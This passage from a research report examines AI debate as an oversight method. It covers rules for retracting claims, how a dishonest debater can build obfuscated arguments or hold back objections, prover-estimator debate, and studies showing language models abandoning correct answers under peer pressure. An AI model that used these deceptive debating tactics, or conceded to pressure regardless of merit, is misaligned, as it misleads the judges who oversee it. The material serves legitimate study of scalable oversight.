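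Barnes and colleagues were also concerned that training might never stabilize. A dishonest debater benefits if its opponent, a copy of itself, cannot predict what it means by an ambiguous claim, but the copies of it that are cross-examined must all give the same meaning.

They illustrate the difficulty with two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are copies of one another, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they cannot coordinate in secret. If one team always plays rock, the other can win by always playing paper. If teammates choose at random to avoid this, they match only a third of the time, and a team that always plays rock will beat them in seven games out of nine. But that team loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors, and so on.

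The group thought that cross-examination had no equilibrium for the same reason. If each player could change strategy independently, the rock-paper-scissors game would have an equilibrium, as every finite game does. But training changes all copies of a model together, so the copies could keep moving from one strategy to the next. The group did not train any models to test this.

### Evasive answers and honest mistakes

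A copy can avoid contradicting itself by refusing to take a position, for example by replying that a claim "is framed in the wrong way". Barnes and colleagues hoped this would stop Bob from using the claim in his own argument, because Alice could show the judge that his copy had declined to endorse it. They still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

The judge also has to distinguish evasion from a fair objection to the question. An honest debater should refuse to answer "yes" or "no" to a loaded question, such as the one about cheating on income tax returns. Another question, "Are viruses alive?", which a commenter gave as an example, may have no right answer until the debaters agree on what "alive" means.

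Honest debaters can also contradict themselves by accident. The rules allow a debater to repeat a question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it prefers. This works well against a liar. If Bob's copies give one meaning 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, ten attempts will produce both meanings in more than 99% of cases. But if Alice's copies garble one answer in twenty, Bob has a 40% chance of getting a bad answer in ten attempts, and he can show the judge that answer and leave out the rest. The judge could more easily tell a liar from an honest debater who made a mistake by seeing all ten answers.

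A deliberate correction can also look like a contradiction. Suppose Alice says that a drug trial assigned patients at random, then checks the trial and withdraws the claim. A copy of her from before the check will still make the claim, and Bob can quote it against her current position, just as she would quote an earlier copy of him to show that he had changed his.

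## The case for letting debaters change their minds

The main argument for letting debaters change their minds is that a rule penalizing retractions also penalizes learning. Alice withdrew her claim about the drug trial because she checked it and found it was wrong. If the judge counts the correction against her, she would have done better to keep quiet or not to check at all.

Suppose Alice would lose 100 points if she lost the debate, and Bob has a 20% chance of winning by exposing her false claim if she stays silent about it. She then loses 20 points on average by staying silent, so she will admit the mistake only if she expects to lose less than that from the retraction penalty and the damage to her case combined. If Bob has only a 5% chance of exposing the claim, she will admit it only if she expects to lose less than 5 points. A fixed penalty is therefore most likely to silence her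 about the mistakes Bob is least likely to find, which are the ones the judge most needs her to admit.

### Why a reasonable person retracts

*The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999), by the philosopher Erik Krabbe, gives arguments for and against letting debaters retract what they have said. In a critical discussion, each side seriously tries to convince the other. One side asserts a claim, the other doubts it, and the discussion succeeds only when one side withdraws its claim or doubt. Krabbe adds that a person who never retracted anything, even when faced with cogent arguments, would hardly count as reasonable.

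He gives a counterexample to this, in which a speaker grants that a man is trustworthy. The other speaker concludes that they must accept the man's statement, and the first replies that perhaps the man is not really trustworthy. This is a problem because the second speaker has already built an argument on what the first one granted. A better record would not help, because nobody disputes what the first speaker said.

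AI debate differs somewhat from a critical discussion. Walton, in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, reserves the word "debate" for exchanges that aim to persuade a third party, where arguments can succeed without being very rational. Because a judge decides the outcome, a debate can finish without anyone retracting a claim. But if a debater finds a mistake and the judge never hears about it, the judge may base the verdict on that mistake.

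### Assertions, concessions and hidden commitments

Krabbe's paper builds on *Commitment in Dialogue*, the 1995 book in which he and Douglas Walton distinguished concessions from assertions. In their system, how freely a player can take back a statement depends on how the player became committed to it.

Players need not defend a *mere concession*, because they have only agreed to let the other side use it in an argument. Alice could stop asserting her figure for hospital stays, so that she no longer has to defend it, but still let Bob argue from it. Krabbe thinks a player who withdraws an assertion should not have to explain why, since the player is giving in to the opponent. In AI debate, the judge might still want an explanation, to tell whether the debater found an error or just lost confidence.

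Concessions vary in how firmly they bind. Players can withdraw some without giving a reason, at least in a relaxed discussion. They can withdraw others, called *presumptions*, only with a justification. For example, if both players normally trust a weather almanac, one who suddenly doubts it has to say what is different this time. A few concessions are fixed, and a player who rejects one has left the discussion. Krabbe suggests that certain principles of medicine might be fixed in a medical discussion, although philosophers could debate them.

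Walton and Krabbe also distinguish open, or "light-side", commitments from hidden, or "dark-side", ones. A hidden commitment is a conviction that a speaker brings to the discussion, perhaps without being aware of it. Speakers cannot withdraw a commitment they do not know they have, so the question of withdrawal arises only once the opponent has brought it to light. In one of Krabbe's dialogues, Peter tells Olga that she has always trusted the almanac completely and that her whole position implies this, and she admits it. Krabbe suggests that one possible rule would bar her from taking the admission back for the rest of the discussion.

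A rule that makes concessions permanent would be risky for language models. A model might agree that it had "always trusted" a source simply because its opponent said so, and the rule would then hold it to that premature concession. The judge would have better evidence of a real commitment if several copies of the model, questioned separately and without leading questions, all said they trusted the source.

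### What falls with a premise

In the *permissive* game, one of two model games in *Commitment in Dialogue*, players explore each other's views and may withdraw both assertions and concessions. Prakken describes the limits on this freedom. Players must withdraw their commitment to a statement before they challenge it. If a player's commitments imply something the opponent has asserted, the player must either concede it or withdraw one of the commitments that imply it. After a retraction, the player's remaining commitments must no longer imply the withdrawn statement.

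The *rigorous* game tests a single point using what the players have clearly said. Players may not withdraw a reason. The only retraction comes at the end, when a player who can no longer defend a thesis must give it up.

Suppose Alice claims that the drug shortens hospital stays (*shorter*) and gives two arguments. The first combines two premises, that stays in the trial were two days shorter with the drug (*gap*) and that chance decided who got it (*chance*). She supports *chance* by saying that the trial's published plan had a computer assign the patients (*plan*). Her second argument is that patients on higher doses went home sooner (*dose*). Bob asks how she knows that the hospital followed the plan. Alice realises that she doesn't know, and wants to withdraw *chance*.

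| Statement | Simple commitment store | Permissive game | Rigorous game |
|---|---|---|---|
| *chance* | Falls | Falls | Alice may not withdraw it |
| *gap* | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| *plan* | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| *dose* | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| *shorter* | Stays | Stays | Falls if Alice has no defence left |

When Alice withdraws *chance* in the permissive game, she also loses *gap*, because it supported *shorter* only in combination with *chance*. If she kept *gap*, Bob would waste time attacking half of an argument she had dropped. She loses *plan* because it supported *chance*. If she kept both *plan* and the step from it to *chance*, her commitments would still imply *chance*. Krabbe calls these further withdrawals *internal stability adjustment*. He originally overlooked separate arguments such as *dose*. After Chris Reed commented on the paper, he limited the rule to reasons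 that work together.

None of this shows that *gap* is false, and Alice can use it again in a new argument. Her main claim also stands. But if Bob defeats *dose* too, she will have to find another argument for *shorter* or withdraw it.

A second rule, *external stability adjustment*, applies when a player rejects the conclusion of an opponent's argument. Suppose Bob has accepted *gap*, *chance* and the step from them to *shorter*, but refuses to accept *shorter*. He must withdraw one of the three. If he chooses *chance*, and has also accepted *plan*, he must then withdraw either *plan* or the step from *plan* to *chance*. He may need one of these statements for his own argument, or it may be a presumption he cannot drop without a reason. Bob is always allowed to reject *shorter*, but he has to find a consistent way to do so.

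To apply these rules, a record-keeper has to know which reasons support which claims. The platform Robinson and colleagues built does not record this, and removes only the withdrawn statement. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) describes a game for experts who make recommendations together. In this game, a retraction removes the statement from the speaker's own store and from a shared list of points on which the participants agree. AI debate would need something similar if the judge treated a point as settled once both debaters accepted it, because the judge would have to reopen the point if either debater took it back.

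### Panels that revise freely

Panels of language models usually have no limits on retraction. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, ran an influential early panel with several copies of one model. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a procedure in which the majority answer after the last round becomes the panel's answer. The models do not have to justify changing their answers and are not penalized for it.

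One of Du and colleagues' examples shows why letting debaters change their minds can help. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model counted 225 gems and another counted 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy corrected the number of rubies to 140 but got the emeralds wrong, and answered 560. When asked again, it gave the right answer, 595. It would have stayed at 225 under a rule that held it to its first answer, and at 560 under a rule that allowed only one correction.

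On arithmetic problems, panels of three copies that revised their answers in this way were right 81.8% of the time, compared with 69.0% when the copies answered separately and voted. This is only indirect evidence for free revision in judged debate, because panel members lose nothing by agreeing. The revising panels also had an extra round of computation.

Du and colleagues found that the models were rather agreeable, and that prompts encouraging them to trust their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. One such prompt instructed a model to treat the other debaters' answers as "additional advice" instead of basing its response on them. Models therefore seem to do better when they can revise their answers but don't do so too readily.

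### Arguments that never finish

In a judged debate, a debater can abuse the same freedom. When Bob defeats *chance*, Alice withdraws it and says that doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients. When he defeats that, she withdraws it too and offers something else. A language model can keep producing reasons for as long as the rules allow, and each retraction looks like honest learning. Krabbe makes this complaint about Hamblin's game, in which both players can retract their commitments endlessly.

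The permissive game does not fully solve the problem. In Prakken's worked example, one player argues from two premises that the other already accepts. The second player grants that the premises imply the conclusion, then withdraws one premise to avoid accepting the conclusion. The game stops after an agreed number of turns, but if it stops there, nobody has won and the argument is unsettled.

Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument developed by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, tries to settle disputes by obliging the loser to retract. Under the rule, quoted in Godden's *Commentary on Krabbe* (2007), the defender must withdraw a claim that the opponent has conclusively attacked, and the opponent must withdraw their doubt if the defender has conclusively defended the claim. In all other cases, both may keep their positions.

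"Conclusively" is less demanding than it sounds, because it refers only to standards the two sides agreed on at the start. *Predicaments of the Concluding Stage* (Krabbe, 2007) defines a defence as conclusive if the opponent had every opportunity to question its premises and inferences, and every one they questioned passed. A premise passes if it is among the agreed starting points, survives an agreed test, or is supported by a further argument that meets the same standard. An inference passes if it survives an agreed test.

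The closing rule is aimed at people like Mrs. Hans, a character in a pragma-dialectical textbook whom Krabbe describes. She opposes a plan for her department store to employ former prisoners. After hearing the arguments, she admits that she can't really say anything more against the plan, but says she still can't agree to it. Under the rule, she would have to withdraw her opposition.

But people sometimes have good reason to behave like Mrs. Hans. Godden points out that someone can run out of objections and still be justified in doubting a claim, because a better-informed person might be able to refute it. Barnes was in this position when she argued with herself about the two water pipes. The rule would have required the honest side to withdraw its doubt, and a judge could easily have read that as agreement. So for obfuscated arguments, a duty to retract could be as harmful as a ban on retracting.

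Godden also thinks pragma-dialectics is too strict about starting points, which nobody may withdraw during the discussion. Two debaters might agree to trust a medical database and then discover that it contradicts other reliable sources. If they cannot withdraw their agreement, they will have to accept conclusions that both have reason to doubt.

Debates also need a rule for who decides when the discussion is over. Krabbe would let either side propose to finish, but fine the proposer a small amount if the other side declined. Godden objects that a losing player could keep declining. He suggests that a player who wants to continue must contribute something new, and perhaps pay a fine otherwise. The recursion payments that Barnes and Christiano designed for AI debate are closer to Godden's version, since they charge the debater who wants another round.

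### A strict game inside a permissive one

Walton and Krabbe compromise by placing the rigorous game inside the permissive one. The players can normally change their minds, but if one refuses to accept something that seems to follow from their own position, the other can demand a rigorous game about that point alone.

Suppose Alice has conceded that doctors chose who got the drug. She has also conceded that, if they did, differences between the patients could explain the two-day gap. Bob says she must therefore accept that such differences could explain the gap. Alice refuses, so Bob demands a rigorous game. Alice cannot withdraw either concession during this game, and Bob wins because the conclusion follows from them.

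Alice now has to concede the conclusion. When the permissive discussion resumes, she may take that concession back only if she also withdraws one of the earlier concessions Bob used to win. She could say, for example, that a computer chose the patients after all. She has still changed her mind, but the judge can see which premise she gave up to do it. If Bob had lost the rigorous game, the discussion would have continued from where it left off.

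The strict round in Walton and Krabbe's system resembles recursion, but less is at stake than under the 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues. The player who loses the round loses only the disputed point, unless that point is the main claim. An honest debater could therefore lose a round over a careless remark and continue the debate.

The rigorous game settles what follows from the players' commitments, but logic alone can't settle factual questions such as whether a hospital followed its plan. An AI version would need a judge to decide such questions within the strict round. It would also need a rule for who decides whether a retraction is acceptable. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) treats a retraction as a proposal to return the conversation to an earlier state, which the other participants can reject. In a zero-sum debate, Bob would have a reason to reject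 any retraction that helped Alice, so the judge would probably have to make this decision too.

An AI debater under these rules would have to mark each statement as an assertion or a concession, so that its opponent knew which statements it would defend. When it withdrew a reason, it would have to identify every claim that depended on it. It would have to keep its premises fixed during a strict round, and give up one of them if it later wanted to reverse the result. How well this would work is uncertain. Prakken notes that Walton and Krabbe proved no properties of their permissive game, and McBurney and Parsons wrote in 2007 that understanding the effects of particular retraction rules would take considerably more research.

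The compromise also leaves Alice some reason to hide her mistakes. Krabbe wants retraction to be "just a bit costly", in that the player has to give up other statements too. That is fairer than a fixed penalty, because a debater who withdraws a minor point loses little. But if withdrawing *chance* would destroy Alice's best argument, and Bob is only 5% likely to discover that it is false, she still does better to say nothing.

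## Whether an unanswered argument counts as conceded

If a debater doesn't answer an argument, the judge has to decide whether she has conceded it, and the four views on concession give different answers. If debaters may never concede, the judge weighs the unanswered argument on its merits. If they should concede weak points, silence is the quickest way to do so, and the debate moves on to what they still dispute. If their commitments bind them, silence may create a commitment, as it does in Mackenzie's dialogue game. If they may freely change their minds, silence doesn't settle the point, because they can return to it later.

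A judge can learn less from a debater's silence the more often that debater lets unsound arguments pass. Suppose Alice never disputes a sound argument and refutes 90% of unsound ones. Her silence then multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by ten. If she has time to refute only 45% of the unsound ones, her silence multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If she can't refute any, the odds don't change.

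One way to avoid guessing what silence means is to require a response. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* gives an example in which three medical experts discuss a patient with fatigue and dry skin. A psychologist recommends three hormone tests. An endocrinologist agrees to two of them, does not mention the third, and proposes to end the discussion. The psychologist refuses to end it until the others respond about the third test. The endocrinologist then explains that the test isn't necessary yet, and the psychologist accepts this. Treating the endocrinologist's silence as consent would have wrongly recorded support for the third test.

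The extra turns are worthwhile for experts who all want the correct diagnosis. But in a zero-sum debate, Bob could use the same right to keep demanding answers until Alice ran out of time.

### Dropped arguments in policy debate

In policy debate, a competitive format in American high schools and colleges, two teams argue for and against a proposal. If a team does not answer an argument, judges normally treat that "dropped" argument as conceded. This gives speakers a reason to make more arguments than their opponents have time to answer. According to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a blog post by a former debater, many debaters read their speeches at about 300 words a minute.

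Time pressure is greatest late in the round. In high school debates, the team opposing the proposal gives an eight-minute speech and then a five-minute one, with only a short cross-examination in between. The other team then has five minutes to answer both. At 300 words a minute, it has 1,500 words to answer 3,900. It may leave a bad argument unanswered simply because it has no time to refute it.

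Language models can write much faster than people can speak, so this convention would need strict length limits in AI debate. Even with those limits, the former debater wonders whether models would save space by arguing in a compressed, inhuman language. A winner of a major tournament in another format replied that human debating teaches more about how debate fails than about how to make it work. He wrote that debaters speak too fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them for it.

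Policy debate has a rule that stops a team from winning with a point the other team had no chance to answer. Each round has four long speeches, called *constructives*, followed by four shorter *rebuttals*, and speakers may not introduce new arguments in a rebuttal. If a debater saves the best point for the final speech, the judge should ignore it. Without this rule, the judge might count the other team's silence as a concession. The former debater recommends a similar rule for AI debate, where trained critics have learned to hold back their strongest criticism until the last turn.

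The ban also affects debaters who have not withheld arguments. If Alice finds the decisive flaw in Bob's case only during the rebuttals, she is not allowed to mention it, and the judge may accept an argument that she can now refute.

Another commenter, a former debater who now works on AI debate, suggested a version of the rule for models. Debaters would have to make each argument in their first speech or in direct response to something new. A critic could not claim in its last speech that a step was wrong if it could have disputed that step earlier. The judge would have to decide what counts as new, and a critic that needed more time to find a flaw could not raise it afterward.

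The same commenter doubted that researchers would learn much more from human debate formats. Human debaters have to present their whole case in their constructive speeches, whereas much of the theory of AI debate concerns arguments too large to write out, where it is hardest to tell what a debater's silence means.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Classic AI debate rules treat an unanswered argument much as policy debate does. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses. Barnes and colleagues likewise assumed in 2019 that an argument was correct if the other debater could not show what was wrong with it. This assumption worked in the debates about counting primes because the honest debater always knew which of the two counts was false.

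They also described a counting problem in which the honest debater does not know this. In a version with invented figures, Alice and Bob are debating how many items on a list of 2⁴⁰ pass some test. Both happen to know the true total, but otherwise they can count exactly only in blocks of 2²⁰ items (about a million) and have to estimate the count for anything larger.

Bob claims a total that is 1,000 too high. He estimates the count for each half of the list, then adjusts both estimates equally so they add up to his false total. On average, each half is 500 too high, which is within the margin of error of Alice's estimates. She knows at least one half is wrong, but she can only guess which to dispute. Bob then splits that half in the same way.

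Bob's argument contains about 1,000 errors. Each time Alice guesses which part to dispute, about half of the remaining errors fall outside the part she chooses. After ten guesses, she can expect only one error in the part she is still disputing. After twenty, she has reached a single block that she can count exactly. If Bob has added few errors in his estimates, the chance that this block contains an error is about one in a thousand. His count for the block is almost certainly right, so Alice loses even though she knew from the start that his total was wrong.

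This is an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano show how someone could construct one in formal logic without knowing where the flaw is. To defend a false claim F, Bob picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true. He then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Alice cannot tell which without finding out whether A is true. Bob can defend each claim with two more, using another statement that is 50% likely to be true, which gives him four claims, only one of them false. After ten levels, he has 1,024 claims at the bottom, and Alice has to find the false one.

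If the judge instead rejected any argument that the opponent called flawed, even when the opponent couldn't say where the flaw was, Bob could defeat Alice's correct arguments too. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Alice uses a quick test to show that the number is not prime, and proves that the test is reliable. Bob answers that the number has no prime factor below a certain size and none above it. Alice knows that one of these claims must be false, but finding out which would help her factor the number, and nobody is known to have factored it. Bob can likewise say that some step in her proof must be wrong, though he doesn't know which.

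In this case, Alice could probably explain to the judge why Bob's failure to find a flaw matters more than hers. Checking her proof is much easier than factoring the number, so if it had a flaw, Bob should have found it. Barnes and Christiano therefore do not think this particular example would defeat debate.

The physics debates were harder to judge. It seemed possible to construct an obfuscated argument for every question studied, and the honest arguments were long too. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 parts each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single part.

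A commenter suggested that Alice could start a separate debate about whether Bob's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that she might not be able to justify her suspicion to the judge. For example, a physicist who has solved many problems may sense that an approach will make things messy without having a step-by-step argument for why.

This evidence comes from a small group of people debating physics, so it does not show how often trained models would produce such arguments. Later experiments have not settled the question, and Irving wrote in a comment that they were too underpowered to detect the problem.

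Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably reveal a flaw, whether because the argument is small or because it would take many errors to make its conclusion wrong.

### Giving probabilities instead of answers

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a format that lets a debater doubt an argument without saying where it fails. Alice, the *prover*, answers a question and breaks her case into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. He does not have to accept or reject any of them, or choose one to dispute.

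Alice instead chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks it into smaller subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those, which together imply a new probability for the subclaim they support. Suppose he originally gave it 60%, but his new answers imply 80%. Alice gains 0.2 times the stake for that round if she said 60% was too low, and loses the same amount if she said it was too high. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the scoring compares Bob's probability with that decision. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

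Suppose Alice is dishonest and offers 100 subclaims, one of which is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can give each one a 99% chance of being true and still say that the main claim is false, because he knows that one of them is false. If Alice picks a subclaim that the judge can check and says that 99% is too low, she has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, so on average she gains nothing. Saying that 99% is too high would not help her either. Under the 2019 rules, Bob would probably have lost this debate because he could not point to the false subclaim.

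Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument. If all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on every one, he can assign each a 99% probability and claim that the conclusion is false. Alice can prove any one of his estimates wrong, but each is off by only one percentage point, so she gains very little.

An honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument, in which small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose the true probabilities are known, and Bob's estimate for each subclaim is off by at most e. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability of the conclusion can then be off by at most ρe.

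| Argument | ρ | Largest possible error in the conclusion if each estimate is off by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Nine true claims, all of which are needed | 9 | 90 points |
| Nine true pieces of evidence, any five of which are enough | 1.8 | 18 points |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem in July 2026. In the corrected version, the developers build a value of ρ into the scoring, and the debate has d levels of subclaims. The guarantee has two parts:

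- If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable argument, her average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however Bob plays.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here p is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

Lying lowers p, which lowers the most Alice can expect to earn against a good estimator, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. For the combined result, Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob responds to it. If both play close to their best, and an honest Alice would lack an answer to at most 1% of questions and a stable argument for at most another 1%, her answers are wrong less than 5% of the time.

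Instability weakens the training signal. Developers may need to run on the order of ρᵈ debates before they see a useful difference between honest and dishonest play. With five levels of arguments, that is about 19 debates if any five of nine pieces of evidence are enough, and about 59,000 if all nine are needed, which is no better than choosing subclaims at random.

The format therefore offers little help with long mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence, as many scientific claims do.

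Buhl and colleagues note that when an argument is unstable, the protocol gives no answer, so instability does not by itself lead to false answers. But a judge could also avoid being fooled by long arguments by rejecting all of them, so the format is useful only if many true answers have stable arguments.

Alice can make an argument more stable by collecting more evidence for each claim, provided that the pieces of evidence are independent. The protocol does not check whether they are. Three medical studies that used the same faulty records might look like three separate reasons to believe that a drug works, and the judge could then accept a false answer. Safety would therefore depend on checking independence in some other way.

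The proof is also limited because it shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs the strategy requires the true answers, so nobody can run it on a question that is too hard to check. The bound on the strategy's size also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For nine subclaims, this factor is about 134 million. A trained model might find a smaller strategy, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

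### A test with small language models

In June 2026, a month before the correction, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reported an attempt to train language models for both roles. Guan and Hou used small Llama models, mostly one with a billion parameters. The debates concerned multiple-choice questions about long passages, and the prover defended the claim that a particular answer was correct. Stronger models stood in for the human judge, checking each final claim several times and deciding by majority vote.

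The estimator trained after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger models' verdicts. The prover trained after every fifth batch, using reinforcement learning. This schedule roughly followed the theory, which requires Bob to have time to adapt to Alice's current strategy.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without clearly improving, and the prover's average reward was usually negative. The prover's behaviour barely changed during training, so an untrained model would probably have done about as well. Guan and Hou saw no clear improvement with models of three and eight billion parameters, although the largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.

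In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage. By answering this way, the estimator concedes nothing, but the judge learns no more than it would from silence.

Guan and Hou conclude that rewards that favour honesty in theory may not teach it in practice. They also argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, but their evidence is weak, since they list small models, short debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. They write that the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. The estimates near 50% fit uninformative play, but a prover that barely changed cannot have learned to exploit those weaknesses.

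Guan and Hou also did not test obfuscated arguments, in which the flaw is hidden, so their results do not show whether giving probabilities protects an honest debater who cannot find the flaw. They plan to test this only after they have more reliable verdicts to train on, an estimator that gives accurate probabilities, and a prover whose subclaims support its answer.

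## Whether language models concede to arguments or to pressure

A judge can learn from a concession only if debaters concede sound objections more often than unsound ones. Experimenters can test whether language models do this by asking questions with known answers and checking which answers the models abandon. Most of the evidence comes from panels of models that discuss and revise their answers without a judge, so it applies only indirectly to judged debate.

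In a panel, a *correction* is a change from a wrong answer to the right one. *Conformity* is a change that follows other models' answers regardless of their merit. A change can be both, because a model that always copies the majority will correct itself whenever the majority is right. A model may also change its answer just because someone asked it to think again.

### Changes without any pressure

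In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a control to separate these cases. They gave five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers subjects from law to physics. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, which left 5,200 answers to study. Each copy then answered again under three conditions, starting from its first answer each time. In the first it saw no other answers, in the second it saw the other four copies' answers, and in the third it also saw their reasoning.

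The copies changed 37% of their answers when given nothing new to read, 47% when they saw the other answers, and 51% when they saw the reasoning too. Peer pressure therefore can't account for the whole 47%. To separate out its effect, Hao and colleagues looked only at the 3,277 answers that had stayed the same in the first condition. The copies switched 960 of these (29.3%) to another copy's answer when they saw the other answers.

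| When the answer changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no other answers in view | 727 | 452 | 744 | 1,923 |
| Only after seeing others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 | 960 |
| Only after also reading their reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 | 487 |

In 36% of the 960 switches, the copy replaced a wrong answer with a right one. In 31%, it gave up a right answer, and in the remaining third it replaced one wrong answer with another.

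These counts give a rough idea of how informative a concession is, if a switch counts as a concession and the objection counts as valid when the copy's first answer was wrong. Among the 3,277 stable answers, the copies gave up 37% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, a ratio of about 1.8. A judge who learned that a copy had switched could raise their estimate of the chance that its first answer was wrong from 55% to 69%. On average, the judge would gain about 0.02 bits from seeing whether a copy switched, roughly a quarter of the information provided by the invented pliant debater's responses.

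Some of the 960 switches may have had nothing to do with the other copies. The control asked each copy to reconsider only once, and an unstable answer can stay the same once by chance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o identical requests and got different answers in 22% of comparisons. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when they showed it its earlier answer and told it to answer again, and 16.7% when they told it to "reconsider". An objection in a debate also invites a model to reconsider, so models would probably sometimes concede even to an objection with no content.

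### How many others disagree

A copy that switched without seeing the others' reasoning could not have been responding to an argument. Switching could still be sensible, because a copy that disagrees with four others is often wrong. But how often a copy of GPT-4o switched depended heavily on how many others disagreed with it. A copy with the right answer abandoned it 6% of the time when three of the other four agreed with it, and 68% of the time when none did. When none agreed and the copy could also read their reasoning, the rate was 96%.

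Hao and colleagues compared right and wrong copies after adjusting for how many others agreed with each one, and they counted wrong copies only if at least one other copy had the right answer. Wrong copies moved to the right answer 33% of the time, while right copies moved to a wrong one 24% of the time. Reading the reasoning raised these figures by similar amounts, to 40% and 32%, so the arguments made copies more likely to switch but no better at choosing which way to move.

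A further test used 250 questions on which GPT-4o had given a wrong answer and stuck to it, and varied the answers shown to it from four supposed peers. GPT-4o ended up correct 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, and 14% of the time when one was right and the other three agreed on a wrong answer. This rose to 61% with two right answers and 89% with three. A single correct dissenter therefore had little effect when it offered no argument.

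### What a wrong argument adds

Hao and colleagues also tested how the way a peer presents a wrong answer affects whether a model adopts it. They told a model that it had previously given the right answer, then showed it a wrong answer from one peer. The peer either stated the answer, insisted that it was correct, added general text that did not help solve the problem, or gave a plausible but false argument about the question itself. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

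| What the peer offered | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| An assertion that it was correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| General text that solved nothing | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| A false argument about the question | 87% | 37% | 54% |

GPT-4o gave way more often to text that merely resembled reasoning than to a bare assertion. The same text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to give way. All three models gave way most often to a false argument about the question.

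The rates are much higher than an ordinary debate would produce, because the 500 cases come from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. In about half of the cases, the "previous answer" was not the one GPT-4o had given. The more elaborate messages were also longer, so length may account for part of their effect.

Even so, the results show that responding to arguments does not guarantee good concessions. A debater may concede prematurely because its opponent sounds confident, but it may also concede because it misjudged a plausible false argument. Telling debaters to ignore tone would help with only the first problem.

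### Right answers that panels lose

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested ten three-model panels drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It compared a majority vote on their first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion. Discussion lowered accuracy for all ten panels on common-sense questions, but raised it for six of them on school mathematics. Models switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right, and were most likely to do so when no other model agreed with them.

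The study did not have models reconsider their answers alone, so it cannot show how many of these losses came from the discussion. The prompt's request for "an updated answer" may also have encouraged changes. And when most first answers are right, more answers can change from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) avoided this last problem by reporting the two rates separately. They ran teams of ten copies of one small model for three rounds. The mathematics problems used unusually large numbers to keep models from relying on memory, and the multiple-choice questions came from subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

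| Model | Problems | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 21.4% | 15.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Mathematics | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Multiple choice | 14.8% | 17.7% |

Qwen corrected wrong answers more often than it abandoned right ones, and Llama did the reverse. Ministral's 70% may partly reflect the limit of 350 tokens (word fragments) per turn on the mathematics problems. The researchers raised the limit for multiple choice after finding that Ministral in particular often failed to answer in the required format.

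By one measure, the copies adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, whether or not it was right. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen's rate was already 77% when each copy saw only two others.

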